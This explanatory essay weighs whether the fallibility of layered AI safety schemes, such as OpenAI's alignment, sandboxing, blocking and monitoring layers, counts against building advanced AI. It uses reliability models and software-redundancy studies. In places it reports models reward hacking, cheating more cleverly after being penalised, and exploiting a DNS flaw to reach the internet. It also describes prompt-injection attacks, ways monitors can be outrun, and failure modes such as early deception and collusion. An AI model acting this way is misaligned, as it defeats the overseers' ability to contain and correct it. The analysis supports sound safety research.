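# Does the risk that safety schemes fail count against building advanced AI?

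## The argument and its terms

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Researchers call it general AI when it is at about the human level and superintelligence when it is far above it. Several companies are trying to build advanced AI. They plan to keep it from causing serious harm by combining many measures, such as training the system to behave well, confining it, monitoring it and having people review its work. Together, these measures form a safety scheme, and a component is any part of the scheme that somebody has to build and run.

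One objection to building advanced AI starts from the plain fact that people make mistakes. It runs as follows:

1. A safety scheme for advanced AI has many components.
2. People can build, configure or run any one of them wrongly.
3. So the scheme is likely to fail, or at least nobody can show that it is unlikely to fail.
4. A failure could be catastrophic and irreversible.
5. So people should not build advanced AI.

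In the argument's conclusion, "refraining" from building advanced AI can mean either never building it or holding off until some stated conditions are met.

### Where the steps come apart

The first two steps are hard to dispute. Step 3 is harder to assess, partly because it contains two claims, that the scheme is likely to fail and that nobody can show it to be reliable. Supporting the first requires knowing how often the components go wrong and what happens to the rest when one does. The second is about the evidence for the scheme's reliability. Similarly, a bridge that no engineer has inspected may be sound, and a person who declines to drive a lorry over it need not believe that it will fall.

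Developers themselves concede part of the weaker claim. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, it is impossible to put a model in every environment it might meet, so the company uses tests and observations in more constrained settings as proxies. OpenAI still regards how well those measurements carry over to unfamiliar situations as a central research question. The concession covers only the model's own behaviour, so it leaves open whether other parts of a safety scheme could make up for the uncertainty.

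The word "fail" also has two meanings here. A component fails when it does not do its job, while a scheme fails when serious harm gets through. A broken component therefore does not show that the scheme has failed unless serious harm also got through.

Step 4 is about how bad a failure could be, which is independent of how likely one is. Even a small chance of failure might be a reason not to build advanced AI if the harm fell on everyone and nobody could undo it, while weekly failures that did trivial harm would give nobody a reason to hold back.

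Step 5 also does not follow from the first four by logic alone. It needs a further premise about which risks people may take. It also depends on what people would give up by not building advanced AI, and whether somebody else would build it anyway. A person can therefore accept the first three steps, or all of the first four, and still reject step 5.

*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents a position of this kind. It reproduces three lectures by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, with an introduction by the interviewer Rob Wiblin. Christiano strongly endorses steps 3 and 4. He thinks that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even, and that nobody can yet count on any of the available fixes. He recommends that developers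 probably slow down now, until there is enough security, governance and risk management to slow down more sharply when it matters, but he does not ask for a permanent stop.

### A safety scheme in practice

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published an account of its safety scheme, which will serve as a running example. A few technical terms need defining first.

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It answers a question by producing the answer piece by piece. Developers can also connect it to tools such as a web browser or a command line, which let it act on computers as well as write. A model working this way is called an agent.

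Much of the later training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader (often another program) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, even when it is a trick nobody wanted. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes this as reward hacking, in which agents complete tasks in risky and unintended ways because doing so earns more reward.

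Many current models also write out step-by-step reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. People and other programs can inspect this text. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat than if it leaves that intention out.

The scheme in that post has four layers: model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. A layer is a component meant to prevent harm even if other layers have failed. Defence in depth is the use of several layers so that safety does not depend on any one of them.

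Model alignment works on the model itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports an earlier, three-part version of the scheme, in which alignment is meant to make harmful or unauthorised actions less likely. A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Sandboxing guards against failed alignment by running the model in a closed-off computing environment, which limits what the model can reach or affect. Blocking safeguards stop a forbidden action when the model attempts it. Monitoring detects worrying behaviour so that people or automatic controls can respond.

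Each of these layers has many parts. For sandboxing during research, OpenAI lists sandboxes that restrict the model's privileges, virtual machines (simulated computers) that separate its work from the physical machine, and network and cloud perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. The company also has teams of its strongest models attack these barriers by trying to reach the live internet, escape, or contact agents the barriers should isolate them from.

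Monitoring works in stages. In the August version of OpenAI's system that Infosecurity Magazine describes, programs called classifiers sort activity into suspicious and harmless, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's tool use, reasoning and actions. OpenAI designed the system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. The Indian Express reports that guidelines OpenAI published in September add an alert to a person on call and an automatic pause of the training run.

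The difference in structure matters for step 1 of the argument. A virtual machine may still hold when a sandbox inside it fails, but in the monitoring relay, an event that the classifier misses never reaches the investigator. Counting a scheme's components does not show which arrangement it has.

How much OpenAI relies on each layer depends on the stage a model has reached, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests models in sandboxes. It is least sure of their alignment then, so it relies on sandboxing and monitoring, and it now trains its frontier models without live internet access. In the second stage, internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, reports that the model can then reach more of the internet, the messaging service Slack,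 code repositories and internal infrastructure. The main worries are that the model will get round security restrictions, leak data or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations. To prevent this, OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring. In the third stage, external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access to the model, and alignment and system-level controls become more important still.

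As a model gains access to the world, the scheme relies less on containment, which engineers can attack and repair, and more on the model's own dispositions, which OpenAI accepts it cannot test exhaustively. The order makes sense because each stage produces evidence about the model before the next one gives it more freedom. But the scheme needs that evidence to be right, and a mistake in gathering it can carry over into the later stages. OpenAI has begun to ask for safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes these as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, and as something OpenAI is still building towards.

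### Implementation errors, design flaws and misuse

The five-step argument is about implementation errors, which are mistakes in building, configuring or running a component whose design may be sound. For example, a mechanic might change a tyre on a well-designed car and forget to tighten the wheel nuts.

A design flaw is a fault in the idea, so it would remain even if everyone built the thing exactly as planned. For example, a car's design might place a brake hose so close to the exhaust that the heat slowly weakens it. Every car built to that design would have the problem, however carefully it was assembled.

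Deliberate misuse is different again, because the machine works and a person chooses to do harm with it. When a thief drives a car through a shop window to rob the shop, the car's brakes may be excellent and its wheel nuts tight.

All three have counterparts in AI. OpenAI's September guidelines, as The Indian Express reports them, include a rule that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If a grader scored the reasoning, training could teach the model to write reasoning that looks good, and monitors would no longer be able to use it as evidence. An engineer who adopted the rule but accidentally let the grader read the reasoning through a wrong setting would have made an implementation error. If a developer had never thought of the rule, its safety scheme would have a design flaw. Misuse would be a customer asking a properly trained and monitored model to help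 break into a company's network.

The line between a design flaw and poor workmanship is less clear in AI than in a garage. A model's behaviour comes from training rather than a specification written in advance, so engineers can carry out the training plan correctly and still get a model that cheats. Christiano and Wiblin describe how models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. That counts here as a design flaw in the training method, because better workmanship would not remove it.

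One event can also involve more than one kind of failure. On 20 September 2026, according to IT之家, a model in training got limited internet access through a weakness in the configuration of DNS, the system that turns web addresses into numerical ones. The weakness was an implementation error in one layer, and the model's use of it points to an alignment failure in another.

The distinction between implementation errors and design flaws affects how much the argument can prove. Implementation errors would remain a problem even if every design question were solved, because no advance in alignment theory would by itself stop a tired engineer from mistyping a setting. One reply is that other industries have long experience with such mistakes and have found ways of catching them. Design flaws are a separate ground for worry. Someone who thinks nobody knows how to align a superintelligence at all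 does not need steps 1 and 2, and a well-run company with careful checklists would not address that concern.

### Karnofsky's objection of 2012

People worried about mistakes in supposedly safe AI designs before today's companies proposed their schemes. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute, a small charity devoted to the dangers of AI. The Institute expected that a future general AI would have a utility function, a measure of how good each outcome is, and would reshape the world to maximise that measure. The Institute hoped to develop a theory for writing a "Friendly" function, one reasonably in harmony with what people want.

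In his first objection in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky imagines that the Institute has built an AI and has a formal argument that its utility function is Friendly. The Institute believes the argument is airtight, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked it. Karnofsky still puts the probability above 90% that switching the AI on would lead to a bad outcome, about as bad as if nobody had tried to make it Friendly.

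He admits that he has no tight argument for the figure. He first offers a comparison with cryptography, from a comment by Wei Dai on the forum LessWrong. Cryptographers prove that a scheme is secure, and later somebody finds that the proof was wrong or used a wrong definition of security. This still happened after decades of practice, and Dai expected proofs about AI to be harder.

Karnofsky thinks even this understates the danger, and he distinguishes several possible errors. The formula might fail to capture the values its programmers had in mind, which is close to an implementation error. It might capture those values faithfully, but the values themselves might be catastrophic in a way nobody foresaw, which is a design flaw. Or the utility function might be fine but the AI's model of the world defective, in a way that shows only after the AI has made large changes to its surroundings.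 He argues that, by the Institute's own reasoning, any of these errors, even a small one, would probably be enough to cause a catastrophe.

This is recognisably a strong form of the argument's first four steps. But where the argument goes on to step 5, Karnofsky concluded that a theory of Friendliness can reduce the risk only to a limited extent, and that people would do better to build a different kind of system, which he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. An agent, in his sense, would work out the best action and then carry it out. He believed that a general AI could be built as a tool, that it could be extraordinarily useful and far safer, and that people could use it to test a utility function experimentally before putting one into an agent. He also concluded that GiveWell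 should not recommend the Institute to donors.

The 90% is one person's estimate for a specific case, in which people rely entirely on a theory and switch on an all-powerful machine without testing it. It rests on his intuition that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops". The figure does not apply to a scheme like OpenAI's, which does have feedback, since the company tests and monitors its models and can hold them back between stages. The third error he describes is the difficult one for such a scheme, because no earlier test would catch a fault that appears only after the AI has greatly changed the world. Contrary to his argument for tools, developers have also built agents. OpenAI's deployments include Codex, which runs on the user's own computer, and the company does much of its monitoring because its models now take actions as well as answer questions.

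## How the failure chances of the parts combine

Step 3 of the argument is that a scheme with many fallible components is likely to fail. Whether this is true depends on what the rest of the scheme does when one component fails. Engineers distinguish two basic arrangements, series and parallel.

In a series arrangement, every component must work. Suppose there are n components, each fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes no other failure more or less likely. Each component works with probability 1 − p, so all of them work with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case the scheme fails:

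chance that the scheme fails = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a scheme needs all 20 of its components to work, and each independently works 99% of the time, the chance that the scheme fails is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With 100 such components, it is about 63%. To bring the 20-component scheme down to a 1% chance of failure, its builders would have to cut each component's failure chance from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000.

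In a parallel arrangement, any one layer is enough to prevent the harm, so the scheme fails only if all the layers do. If they fail independently, the formula is:

chance that the scheme fails = pⁿ

If four layers each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all four fail is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Each layer is ten times as likely to fail as a component in the series example, yet the whole scheme is about 1,800 times less likely to fail. Adding a component raises the chance of failure in a series scheme but lowers it in a parallel one.

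Most real schemes mix the two. Suppose a developer has 80 components that each work 99% of the time. If all 80 must work, the scheme fails 55% of the time. Suppose instead that the components are split into four layers of 20. Every component in a layer must work for that layer to work, but the scheme needs only one working layer. Each layer then fails 18% of the time, and all four fail only about 0.1% of the time. The chance that at least one component is broken is 55% in both cases.

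So the first two steps of the argument support the conclusion that something in a large safety scheme is probably wrong at any given time. They don't support the conclusion that the whole scheme will probably fail, unless its components are in series. The 0.1% figure is a best case because it assumes the layers fail independently. If one fault could disable all four layers, the chance of failure could be as high as that of a single layer.

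### Sorting OpenAI's scheme

OpenAI intends its four layers (alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring) to back each other up. For example, a model in training might be able to do harm if it reached the live internet. That harm would happen only if alignment failed and the model tried to reach the internet, the sandbox failed to contain it, the blocking safeguards allowed the action, and monitoring missed it or responded too late. The barriers inside the sandboxing layer back each other up in the same way.

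The monitoring relay instead works in series, so it fails if any step fails. The classifier, the investigator and the alert must each work, and the person on call must then read the alert and act on it. If each of those five steps works 95% of the time, the whole relay fails about 23% of the time. The automatic pause that OpenAI added in September could help. If it takes effect without waiting for the person on call, the layer can still work when an alert is missed, but not when the event itself is missed.

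Security at nuclear sites depends on a similar sequence of steps. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) says that a security system must detect, delay and defeat attackers. Even the best guard force is no help if nobody notices the attack, or if the attackers finish before the guards arrive.

When a model acts quickly, OpenAI's monitoring and containment partly depend on each other. OpenAI aims for an alert within 30 minutes, so monitoring would prevent a harm that takes five minutes only if the sandbox or a blocking safeguard delayed the model for long enough. A parallel formula that counted monitoring and containment as two independent layers would therefore underestimate the chance of failure in such cases.

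The number of layers also depends on the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) illustrates this with a model of an insurance company's AI assistant. The detection rates are illustrative assumptions, so the results show only how layers combine. In one kind of attack, a user types instructions meant to override the assistant's rules. The language model refuses 60% of these attempts, a filter on incoming text catches 70% and a filter on the answers catches 50%. All three miss 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 of the attempts, or 6%.

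In another attack, somebody hides the instructions in a document that the assistant will fetch and read. The filter on incoming text doesn't check that document, so adding the filter lowers the attack's success rate only from 80% to 76%. In a third case, an employee's request makes the assistant fetch files the employee has no right to see. The model and both filters miss every such request, and only access control on the files stops it, so a scheme with several layers has just one against that harm.

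OpenAI's scheme has gaps of the same sort. Suppose a model writes subtly faulty code and an engineer, seeing nothing wrong, installs it outside the sandbox. Even a perfect sandbox would not prevent the harm, so preventing it would depend on alignment, monitoring and the engineer's review. Counting layers is therefore informative only for a specific harm, and only if the count leaves out the layers that harm would bypass.

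### The Swiss cheese model

Some philosophers have used the parallel arrangement to estimate whether humanity will survive AI at all. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, adopt the Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which each layer of protection is like a slice of cheese with holes in it and an accident happens only if it finds a way through every slice. They describe four layers:

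- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight.** People can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Only alignment and oversight are parts of a safety scheme in the sense used so far. A technical plateau would mean that nobody could build the dangerous systems, and a cultural plateau would mean that the whole world refrained from building them. The model therefore combines the chance that safety schemes fail with the chance that the world comes to need them. Destruction here covers extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to control their own lives, over a few thousand years.

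To get the probability of destruction, Cappelen and colleagues multiply four numbers:

P(destruction) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails, given that the technical plateau failed) × P(alignment fails, given that both plateaus failed) × P(oversight fails, given that the other three failed)

This differs from pⁿ because each factor is the chance that a layer fails given that the earlier ones have failed, so the layers need not be independent. The paper compares the calculation to tossing up to four biased coins and stopping at the first heads, with humanity destroyed only if all four land tails.

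They then try different assumptions. The table gives the chance that each layer succeeds if the earlier ones have failed, and the resulting chance of destruction.

| Imagined person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
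| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

They also imagine a hesitant pessimist, who puts each layer's chance of success somewhere between 5% and 25%. The chance of destruction then lies between about 32% and 81%. (The paper gives the lower figure as 24%, but 0.75⁴ is about 32%.)

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each layer's chance of failing, and so by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561, on the chance of destruction. None of the inputs is a measurement, so the table cannot show who is right, but it does show what a person must believe to dismiss the risk. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity leaves a 20% chance that both fail. To keep the chance of destruction below 5%, that person must think alignment or oversight would then work more than three times out of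 four. Cappelen and colleagues think each layer faces difficulties serious enough to make the strong optimist's confidence unreasonable, and they put the risk at 5% or more.

They doubt oversight because most safety techniques depend on a fallible bottleneck, such as a human overseer or a shutdown switch, and oversight has to keep working for thousands of years. Layers can back each other up on any one occasion, but the series formula still applies across occasions because the scheme has to survive all of them. If a scheme fails 1 time in 10,000 and faces 10,000 independent tests, the chance that it fails at least once is 63%.

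That total depends on the risk staying constant. If the chance of disaster were 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total over all future time would be less than 2%. Cappelen and colleagues consider the hope that AI itself will improve safety this quickly. They reply that new capabilities would keep creating periods when the old safeguards lagged behind, and that over a long enough time the risk from those periods would add up to a high chance of destruction. This follows only if the dangerous periods keep coming without becoming much milder or rarer. They give reasons to expect this, such as developers' temptation to turn every gain in safety into more power, but no data on how quickly the risk would fall.

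### When an added safeguard adds risk

Both formulas treat a component's chance of failure as fixed, whatever else the builders add. The sociologist Charles Perrow disputes this in *Normal Accidents*. He argues that engineers usually respond to danger by adding warnings and safeguards, which make the system more complicated and may create new kinds of accident.

The theory applies to systems with two properties, which *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines. A system has interactive complexity if its components can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. It has tight coupling if a change in one part rapidly affects others, so that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. An assembly line lacks interactive complexity because a failure in the middle of the line does not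 interact with other parts in unexpected ways (Perrow, *Accidents, Normal*). Perrow holds that accidents are inevitable in systems with both properties, and that people should not build such systems if an accident would be extremely serious. His position is close to the five-step argument, but he also claims that adding safeguards makes things worse.

Dulac and colleagues describe a 1966 accident at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. Its builders had installed a piece of zirconium inside the reactor as an additional safety feature. The piece broke off and stopped coolant from reaching the core, and part of the core melted. The parallel formula doesn't account for accidents like this, because it assumes that a failed layer merely stops protecting.

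AI safety schemes can interact in similar ways. If a developer ignored OpenAI's rule against letting graders score the chain of thought, a measure meant to improve alignment could damage monitoring.

Dulac and colleagues accept most of what Perrow says about backups but call his conclusion too pessimistic. They say he considers only one way to make a system safer, which is redundancy, or having spare components that can do the same job. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the links between its parts. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart so they have time to correct a mistake before it causes harm. Engineers also don't have to foresee every accident. For example, a ship can carry lifeboats even though nobody has listed all the ways it might sink.

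Some of OpenAI's measures are of this simpler kind. Training a model without live internet access removes an opportunity for harm, whereas another classifier would add something else to maintain. It is less clear how far a developer can simplify. Dulac and colleagues say simpler designs can usually meet the same basic goals, but a company that sells agents wants them to act quickly on many connected systems, and each new connection brings back some of the coupling.

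People can also cancel out the benefit of a safeguard by changing how they behave. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) examined plans to post more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He gave three reasons why extra guards might make a site less secure. A single fault, such as a recruit working for the attackers, can defeat all of them. Each guard may do less because others are on duty, which Sagan called social shirking. And managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

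Bunn's reply to Sagan shows how much depends on the size of these effects. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each further guard lowers the effectiveness of everyone on the team by 15 percentage points. The parallel formula then gives 84% protection with two guards, 76% with four, 56% with five and zero with six. Bunn instead assumes that each new guard cuts the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value. As guards are added, protection then rises to about 92% before slowly declining. If the cut is only 5%, protection rises to almost 100% and stays there for any realistic number of guards.

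There was no public data showing which curve was right. Bunn suggested testing this with mock attacks, and added that a larger force might fight harder if its members thought they could win. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Shared faults could make extra guards counterproductive and shirking made this worse, but risk-taking by managers did not make the system backfire. The simulation shows that extra guards can backfire under its assumptions, but not how often they do at real sites.

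The equivalent of shirking in an AI company would be an engineer who skims an alert because three automated systems have already looked at the case. If three independent layers each fail 10% of the time, harm gets through all of them once in 1,000 cases, and a fourth such layer would cut this to once in 10,000. If the fourth layer made people careless about the other three, each of those would have to fail about 22% of the time before the gain disappeared. A new layer that could itself cause the disaster, as the zirconium did, would do more harm than good if it caused one in more than about 1 case in 1,100. This threshold gets lower as the existing layers get better.

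Cappelen and colleagues describe a slower way for a safeguard to backfire, in which one layer's success can weaken another layer. In their imagined example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing an accident saves lives and may hardly change the chance of a ban.

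### Does multiplying stages mislead?

All of these calculations break a large question into stages and multiply their probabilities. One objection is that people may misjudge these conditional probabilities or leave out other routes to the same outcome.

The chance that every safety layer fails is found by multiplying the chance that each layer fails given that the earlier ones have failed. If a disaster requires four layers to fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing whatever happens to the others, the risk is 1 in 10,000. For monitoring, 10% may be a fair estimate with an ordinary model on an ordinary day. But a misaligned model that has already got through a sandbox and a blocking safeguard is probably also good at hiding, so monitoring is more likely to fail. If the four chances were really 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, the risk would be about 1%, a hundred times higher.

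The same claim also leaves out harms that bypass the layers, such as someone stealing the model and running it elsewhere. Overlooking such routes is a familiar mistake in older industries. *Organizational Management of Long-Term Risks*, a report on transporting nuclear waste, lists human errors in risk estimates, including overconfidence that all possible failure modes have been foreseen.

Both mistakes usually make the product too small, so an outcome tends to look less likely than it is when someone divides it into many necessary stages. A developer who says that disaster requires many failures will therefore tend to underestimate the chance of disaster.

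An opponent of building AI can make the same mistake in the other direction by splitting safety into many requirements. Suppose the opponent lists ten things that must all go right, gives each a 90% chance, and multiplies these to get only a 35% chance of safety. The ten may be linked, because a competent and careful company is likely to get most of them right together. The list may also leave out some routes to safety, such as a later layer catching what an earlier one missed. Step 3 of the five-step argument has this form if it treats every component as indispensable.

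The errors do not always run in these directions. One failure can make people more careful and so make the next less likely, as when an accident leads to a ban. A list of necessary failures can also leave some out. Cappelen and colleagues admit there may be ways to survive besides their four. A fifth layer with a 50% chance of success would halve the moderate optimist's figure, from 6.25% to about 3.1%. They see no obvious reason why such additions would vindicate the strong optimist.

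Multiplication is sound if the conditional estimates are right and the list is complete, so the objection is no reason to abandon it. A sensible check is to estimate separately the chance of harm by a route not on the list, because the total risk cannot be lower than that chance. If it is 1%, the four-layer scheme can be at most 99% safe, even if its layers fail together only once in 10,000 cases. A fifth layer against the listed routes would leave the 1% unchanged.

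## Why separate safeguards can fail together

The calculation that put the chance of all four layers failing at 1 in 10,000 assumed that they fail independently. Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for cases where one fault or condition makes several components fail.

In a lecture on risk assessment for nuclear plants, Zio (2025) lists some typical causes of safeguards failing together: extreme environmental conditions, hardware that several systems share, and human mistakes in operation or maintenance. His example is the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear power plant. Failures can also spread. If several components share a load and one fails, the others must carry more. An AI company would have the same problem if a faulty classifier sent every event to human reviewers, who then missed the dangerous one.

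A shared cause also needs some way to reach each component. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) calls this the coupling mechanism. Suppose a sandbox and a monitor read their list of permitted websites from the same file. If an engineer adds a dangerous site by mistake, the sandbox lets the model reach it and the monitor treats the traffic as normal. The mistake is the shared cause, and the file is the coupling mechanism. Giving each component its own list would remove this coupling, although the same engineer might still add the dangerous site to both lists.

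### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to include common-cause failures in the arithmetic is the beta-factor model. Let p be the chance that a layer fails, and let β (beta) be the share of its failures that come from a cause common to all the layers. The model assumes that every layer fails when that cause occurs, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for engineering software, explains. If the remaining failures are independent, then for n layers:

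chance that all the layers fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Suppose four layers each fail 10% of the time, and a tenth of each layer's failures come from a common cause that defeats all four (β = 0.1). The common cause then occurs 1% of the time. Independent failures of all four add less than 0.01%, so all four layers fail together about 1% of the time, a hundred times as often as they would if they were fully independent.

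Adding more layers hardly helps, because the rate at which they all fail together can't fall below βp. Two such layers fail together about 1.8% of the time, three about 1.07% and ten about 1%. Reducing β does help, but it has to be very small. Even if only one failure in a hundred comes from the common cause, four layers fail together about 0.11% of the time, eleven times the rate for four independent layers.

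These values of β are only illustrations. Most models of this kind take their numbers from operating records, as Shorthill and colleagues note, and an AI system that does not exist yet has none. The model is also crude, since a real fault might disable two of four layers and leave the others working. β stands for potentially significant links that the model does not represent explicitly, which is how the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, describes common-cause terms in a plant's risk model.

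### An experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether people who work separately make mistakes independently. It studied a method in which several teams each write a program from the same specification. The versions run side by side, and if their answers differ, the system uses the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, the system should be far more reliable than any one of them.

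Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read radar data and use fifteen conditions to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

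Of the students' 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on two of them. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. A common background at one university did not explain the joint failures, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities.

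Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who promoted the method, and from his former students. They said that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual process with classroom programmers, that 200 tests were too few, and that a problem specified in six pages left little room for different solutions. Their own UCLA study used what they considered a more rigorous process. Of the 82 faults it removed before accepting the programs, only one pair was identical.

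Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). Their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA study that published failure rates. The 200 tests were only an entry check for the experiment, and the students had already done their own testing. The UCLA team had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make programs fail on the same input, and a voting system is vulnerable to any such shared failure. UCLA's 64-page specification also prescribed the algorithms, which gave programmers less freedom to differ.

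The reply compares five experiments, only two of which tested whether programs failed independently, and both found that they did not. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports one of the two, a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities. Avizienis's former student John Kelly was a co-author. These results are good evidence against assuming independence, but weaker evidence about how strongly failures would be correlated in professional work, since students wrote the programs in all of these experiments.

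Using several versions still helped a good deal. In the Knight and Leveson experiment, an average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while an average group of three, deciding by vote, failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on about 1. Voting therefore cut failures by a factor of about 17, but a designer who had multiplied the failure rates would have expected a factor of several hundred.

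People have begun experimenting again with writing many versions of the same program, because language models have made this easy, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). If one model writes all the versions, they may contain the same mistakes.

### Why hard cases defeat separate teams

Some of the students' faults were slips, such as typing one variable in place of another. The faults that several programs shared were generally more obscure. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Another part of the task was to check whether three points lay on a straight line. More than one student remembered that the angle at one of the points could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees.

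The students had gone wrong at the same difficult places, and neither mistake came from the specification. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts they had found hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. Ordinary testing may add to the effect by catching a larger share of careless slips than of shared misconceptions.

Programs can fail together even if the teams that wrote them never speak to each other. Suppose one input in 100 is hard, and every program has a 50% chance of failing on it but gets the other 99 right. Each program then fails 0.5% of the time. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in 40,000 (0.5% × 0.5%). But the same inputs are hard for both programs, so both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, or one input in 400 overall.

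An input's difficulty is the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on it. If the average difficulty is p, the chance that two teams' programs both fail on a random input is p² plus the variance of the difficulty, so it equals p² only if every input is equally hard.

Separate AI safeguards can fail together when the same kind of case is hard for all of them. For example, a model may write subtly faulty code that an engineer installs outside the sandbox. The people who score the model's work in training may miss this kind of flaw, and so may the classifier that screens the code and the engineer who reviews it. Keeping these checks separate would not make the flaw easier to see.

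### Seven alignment techniques compared

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how far the techniques for aligning AI have weaknesses in common. They released the paper in 2025 and presented it in 2026 at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). It covers seven techniques:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and training strengthens the kind they prefer.
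- In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI does the judging, using principles that people have written down.
- In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will end up better than its supervisor.
- In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- In representation engineering, researchers find the internal activity that goes with a concept such as honesty, and alter it to change the model's behaviour.
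- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions, with stated uncertainty, but does not pursue goals.
- In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, trains a stronger AI on the combined work, and repeats the process.

Dung and Mai then consider seven failure modes, which are conditions under which a technique might not provide safety:

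- **Cost:** the technique is so expensive, in money or performance, that developers are unwilling or unable to use it.
- **Capability jump:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves very suddenly.
- **Early deception:** a model begins pretending to be aligned early in its development.
- **Collusion:** AI systems work together to defeat a safeguard that relies on one of them checking another.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
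- **Hard evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Bad generalisation:** what a model learned in alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai think the technique is prone to the failure mode.

| Technique | Cost | Capability jump | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalisation |
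|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
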